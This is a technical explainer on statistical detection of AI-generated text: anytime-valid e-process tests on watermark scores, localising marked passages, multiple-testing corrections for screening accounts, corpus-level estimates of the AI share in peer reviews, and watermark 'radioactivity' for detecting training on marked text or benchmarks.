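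The tester can check the stake after every token and stop at any time, because no stopping rule can raise the average final stake in a fair game above the starting stake of 1. By Ville's inequality, at most 1% of unmarked texts can ever reach a stake of 100, however long they are. If 2% did, a gambler who always quit at 100 would finish with an average stake of at least 0.02 × 100, or 2, which is impossible when every bet is fair. The inequality still holds if the tester changes λ along the way, as long as each bet depends only on earlier tokens. Repeated phrases break the guarantee because their numbers are already known, so the tester must skip them here too.

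### Choosing the bets

The best λ depends on how much choice the model had. Luo and colleagues show that if the score −log(1 − U) averages μ in marked text, the stake grows fastest with λ = 1 − 1/μ, at a rate of μ − 1 − ln μ nats per token. When every token is a choice between two equally likely options, μ is 1.5, so the best λ is 1/3 and the growth rate is about 0.095 nats per token. Reaching a stake of 100 then takes about 49 tokens, compared with seven for an ideal test that uses the model's probabilities. If every second token is forced, μ falls to 1.25 and the test needs about 171 tokens, of which 86 are free choices.

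Testers don't know μ in advance, so Luo and colleagues estimate it from the earlier tokens or split the stake between several values of λ. Their method needs only a few running totals. The method that Su and colleagues published in February 2026 looks back over all the earlier tokens and offers three ways to bet:

- An adaptive stake uses a fixed payout curve but decides how much to bet from what would have worked best so far.
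- A fitted curve also learns the shape of the payout from the earlier tokens.
- The third option divides the initial stake equally between these two and adds up the results.

Su and colleagues recommend the third option. They also prove that, if the tester sees only the chosen tokens' random numbers, every unbiased e-process that can't be improved is a product of such bets.

### The cost in power and the delay before detection

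A test that can stop at any time has somewhat less power than one planned for a fixed number of posts. In the example with an average z-score of 0.8, an e-process with ideal bets gains 0.8²/2, or 0.32 nats, per post and flags a machine-run account after about 16 posts on average. By the 25th post it has flagged about 85% of such accounts, compared with 95% for a test planned for exactly 25 posts. But the e-process lets the tester flag many accounts sooner and keep testing the rest.

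Su and colleagues compared e-processes with ordinary sum tests on text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. When they checked the sum tests after every token, the false-positive rate quickly rose far above its target. At a fixed length, some sum tests, especially Aaronson's original score, detected more watermarked text. The averaged e-process had roughly comparable power overall and sometimes outperformed the best sum test. It has an advantage at low temperatures because later predictable tokens can't undo a detection.

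The researchers also imitated human editing by replacing 10%, 30% or 50% of the token scores after the first 50 tokens with random numbers. All the methods missed more texts as the share of replaced scores increased. But an e-process may finish before the editing starts, since it doesn't have to average over the later text.

In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (September 2026) measured the delays for the same model and the same three betting methods. They generated 500 marked texts of 700 tokens at each of two temperatures and set a target false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows the average number of tokens before detection, counting undetected texts as 701.

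| Betting method | Temperature 1, standard threshold | Temperature 1, lower threshold | Temperature 0.5, standard threshold | Temperature 0.5, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stake | 7.5 | 6.3 | 66 | 55 |
| Fitted curve | 8.1 | 7.2 | 135 | 111 |
| Average of the two | 7.0 | 6.0 | 69 | 58 |

At a temperature of 0.5, much of the delay comes from texts that the test never flagged. With the standard threshold, the averaged e-process detected 93.6% of the marked texts at this temperature, and took about 25 tokens on average to detect them. At a temperature of 1, every method detected every marked text within 50 tokens.

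Lower thresholds recover some of the lost power. The standard threshold of 20 limits false positives for any e-process, however long the test runs, so it is stricter than necessary for a 700-token text. Ding and colleagues simulated 4,999 unmarked texts, recorded the highest stake each reached, and set the threshold so that about 5% exceeded it. This gave thresholds between 9.4 and 9.9. On real unmarked text, their false-positive rates were 3.0% to 6.0%, compared with 1.0% to 3.2% for the standard threshold. To use these lower thresholds, the tester has to fix the maximum length in advance and can't test beyond it.

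These delays are probably much shorter than those for current assistants, because OPT-1.3B isn't trained to follow instructions and its output has more entropy than theirs. A 1% false-positive rate would also require about 50% more evidence.

Luo and colleagues also used small models, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, in their July 2026 experiments. In simulations, their e-processes had similar power to fixed-length tests but could stop much earlier. They also tested a rival e-value method that estimates the token probabilities with a second language model. It worked well when the second model was the one that generated the text. With a smaller model from the same family, it still missed many marked texts even as the texts got longer.

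### Why e-processes don't fix style evidence

Chen and Wang apply the same betting idea to scores from detectors that don't use a key. Each time an account publishes a text, the software draws a text at random from a pool of human writing and bets on the difference between the two texts' scores. The expected number of texts before detection grows as the average difference shrinks.

The guarantee on false positives covers only people whose average score equals the pool's. Chen and Wang acknowledge that the test is about averages, and that it identifies machines only if human sources match the pool. But people differ, and with a correlation of 0.1, a typical person's average lies about 0.3 standard deviations from the pool's. Even with the best possible bets, the test would take roughly 200 posts to flag this person, but it would eventually do so with near certainty. Because the test bets in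 both directions, it can also flag someone whose writing looks less machine-like than the pool.

### Finding a marked passage in a long text

Pooling all the tokens in a long document can hide a short watermarked passage. Suppose 200 tokens of a 4,096-token report carry a green-list watermark, and 75% of those 200 are green. The passage alone has a z-score of 7.1, but the whole report has a z-score of only 1.6 because the unmarked tokens add noise. The tester therefore needs to find the passage before testing it.

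Searching for a passage also requires more evidence, as it does for watermarks that use a shared random sequence. In a stream of one million tokens, trying every starting point can add up to ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, to the evidence needed. If the test recovers 0.1 nats per token, a passage of known length then needs about 184 tokens for a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 46 tokens at a known position. Trying different passage lengths raises the number of tokens needed a little more.

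*Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, November 2026) presents a search method that avoids scoring every token, which can be slow for some watermarks. The method divides the document into blocks and samples a few tokens from each. It then concentrates on blocks with strong evidence of a watermark, their neighbours, and blocks close to the threshold. Each token contributes a factor like those in an e-process, and the product of a block's factors is its e-value.

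Next, the software ranks the blocks by e-value. It flags the top blocks if the lowest e-value among them is at least

N / (αC),

where N is the number of tokens in the document and C is the number of tokens in the flagged blocks. In a document of 4,096 tokens with α = 5%, flagging a single 100-token block requires an e-value of about 820. Flagging ten such blocks requires only about 82 for each. The rule keeps the expected share of wrongly flagged tokens, among all the flagged ones, at or below 5%, even if the blocks depend on each other.

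In the experiments, each document had 4,096 tokens in 40 blocks and contained five passages of 160 to 240 tokens from a watermarked model. Some passages were diluted with unmarked text, and a block counted as marked only if more than 60% of its tokens came from the watermarked model. With four types of watermark on text from Qwen2.5-7B, the software scored a fifth of the tokens and found 88% to 90% of the marked ones, and about 95% of the tokens it flagged were marked. The best competing method found 65% to 72%, and about 86% of the tokens it flagged were marked. The passages were fairly long, so the results don't show that the software could find a single marked sentence.

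### Screening thousands of accounts

A platform that tests many accounts needs a stricter threshold than one that investigates a single suspect. Suppose it screens 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are machine-run, and pools 25 posts from each. At a 1% false-positive rate and 95% power, it correctly flags 95 accounts and wrongly flags 99, so fewer than half of the flagged accounts are machine-run.

The simplest correction is to divide the false-positive rate by the number of accounts. To have at most a 1% chance of wrongly flagging anyone, the platform would set the false-positive rate for each account at one in a million. In the example with an average z-score of 0.8, this raises the number of posts needed for 95% power from 25 to 64.

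If the platform can accept a few mistakes, it can instead limit the expected share of flags that are wrong to α. The e-BH procedure, which Wang and colleagues adapted for passages, uses one e-value per account. With m accounts, the platform may flag the k accounts with the highest e-values if each e-value is at least m / (αk). To flag a single account out of 10,000 with α = 5%, it needs an e-value of 200,000, or 12.2 nats. If it flags 100, each needs only 2,000, or 7.6 nats. At 0.32 nats per post, the average account would reach 12.2 nats after about 38 posts and 7.6 nats after about 24. The guarantee holds even if accounts copy one another's posts, as long as each account's own e-value is valid.

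Correcting for the number of tests cannot fix a biased score. If a style-based detector consistently gives certain people high scores, screening more accounts will flag more of those people. The platform also needs to know which posts belong together. Chen and Wang describe a 2019 experiment in which GPT-2 wrote 1,001 of the 1,810 comments on a proposed US healthcare waiver. If each comment in such a campaign comes under a different name, the platform cannot pool comments by account, but it may still be able to estimate what share of the whole collection is machine-written.

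### Estimating the AI share of a whole collection

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate this share without judging any individual document. They treat a collection as a mixture of two kinds of text,

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the distribution of human writing, Q is the distribution of AI writing and α is now the share of AI text. Suppose a certain adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in the collection, the AI share is (2 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 10%. The same word says little about one sentence. A sentence that contains it has a 55% chance of being AI-written, and 89% of AI sentences don't contain it at all.

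The full method combines the evidence from many adjectives in four steps:

1. The researchers collected peer reviews written before ChatGPT and had a language model review the same papers under the same instructions.
2. They measured how often each adjective appeared in a human sentence and in an AI sentence, leaving out technical terms.
3. They tested the method on artificial mixtures with a known AI share.
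4. For the real collection, they chose the α that made the observed sentences most probable, by maximising Σ log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)) over all sentences x.

On the artificial mixtures, the method's estimation error was 3.4 times lower than that of existing AI text detectors when the test reviews resembled the reference reviews, and 4.6 times lower when they didn't. The method also needed less than a ten-millionth of the computation. It avoids the errors that come from classifying each document and then counting the flags.

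Liang and colleagues applied this method to reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They estimated that a model had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, not counting spell-checking and minor edits. The estimates were 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. In the ICLR reviews, the probability of "meticulous" appearing in a sentence had risen 34.7-fold. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant sign of AI use.

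Comparing estimates across groups of reviews can also show where AI use is more common. Estimated AI use was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and among reviewers who didn't reply to the authors' responses. It was lower in reviews that cited other research. These results don't identify which reviewers used AI.

A large collection makes the random error small. With 50,000 independent sentences, the 10% estimate in the one-word example has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. An error in the assumed human baseline matters more. If people in the collection use the adjective in 1.5% of sentences instead of the assumed 1%, because of their field or because the word has become fashionable, the true AI share is about 5%. Collecting more sentences doesn't reduce this error.

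*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) examines this problem in academic publications from 2025. For each combination of country and field, it estimates the AI share twice, once with a common human baseline and once with a baseline from the same country and field. The difference between the two estimates shows how much of an apparent gap in AI use between groups could come from the choice of baseline. The paper also applies the method to publications from 2021, before ChatGPT, when the estimate should be close to zero.

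A related method needs no sample of AI writing. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared how often words appeared in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release with the frequencies predicted from earlier trends. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. The true share could be higher because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the words that became unusually common. In the one-word example, the adjective appears in one percentage point more sentences than expected, so this method would show only that AI had affected at least 1% of them. The mixture estimate of 10% depends on the assumption that the models and prompts people used resemble those in the reference sample. Both methods depend on the human baseline and become less reliable as people adopt words that AI made popular or tell models to avoid them.

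### Detecting a model trained on watermarked text

Watermark evidence can also survive in a model that learned from marked text. Whatever the preceding few tokens are, the next token in marked text is green slightly more often than it would be in unmarked text, and a model trained on enough marked text picks up the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander and colleagues, calls this trace "radioactivity". The key holder can look for it by collecting the suspect model's predictions and counting the green tokens.

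The trace may be far too weak to detect in one output, but the tester can usually collect many. Suppose half of the vocabulary is green and training raised the green share of the model's predictions to 51%. About 45,000 independently scored tokens would give an average p-value of 10⁻⁵. If the share rose only to 50.1%, the tester would need about 4.5 million tokens. As with posts, repeated sequences don't count as new evidence, so the tester needs many different contexts.

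*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that training on watermarked text can be detected with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text is watermarked. Sander and colleagues found that training on a model's output is hard to detect in the most realistic settings if the output has no watermark. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) finds that the test's power also depends on the size of the trained model, the training method and the share of green tokens (those the watermark favors) in the marked text. Predictable text leaves a weaker trace because it gives the watermark less room to raise that share.

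*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* applies the test to benchmarks, the sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. Training on a benchmark's questions would inflate a model's score, and if the questions are watermarked, their publisher can check whether this has happened. The publisher has the model predict each token of a question and checks whether the prediction is green, given the tokens before it. A single short question provides almost no evidence, but the publisher can add up the results over the whole benchmark.
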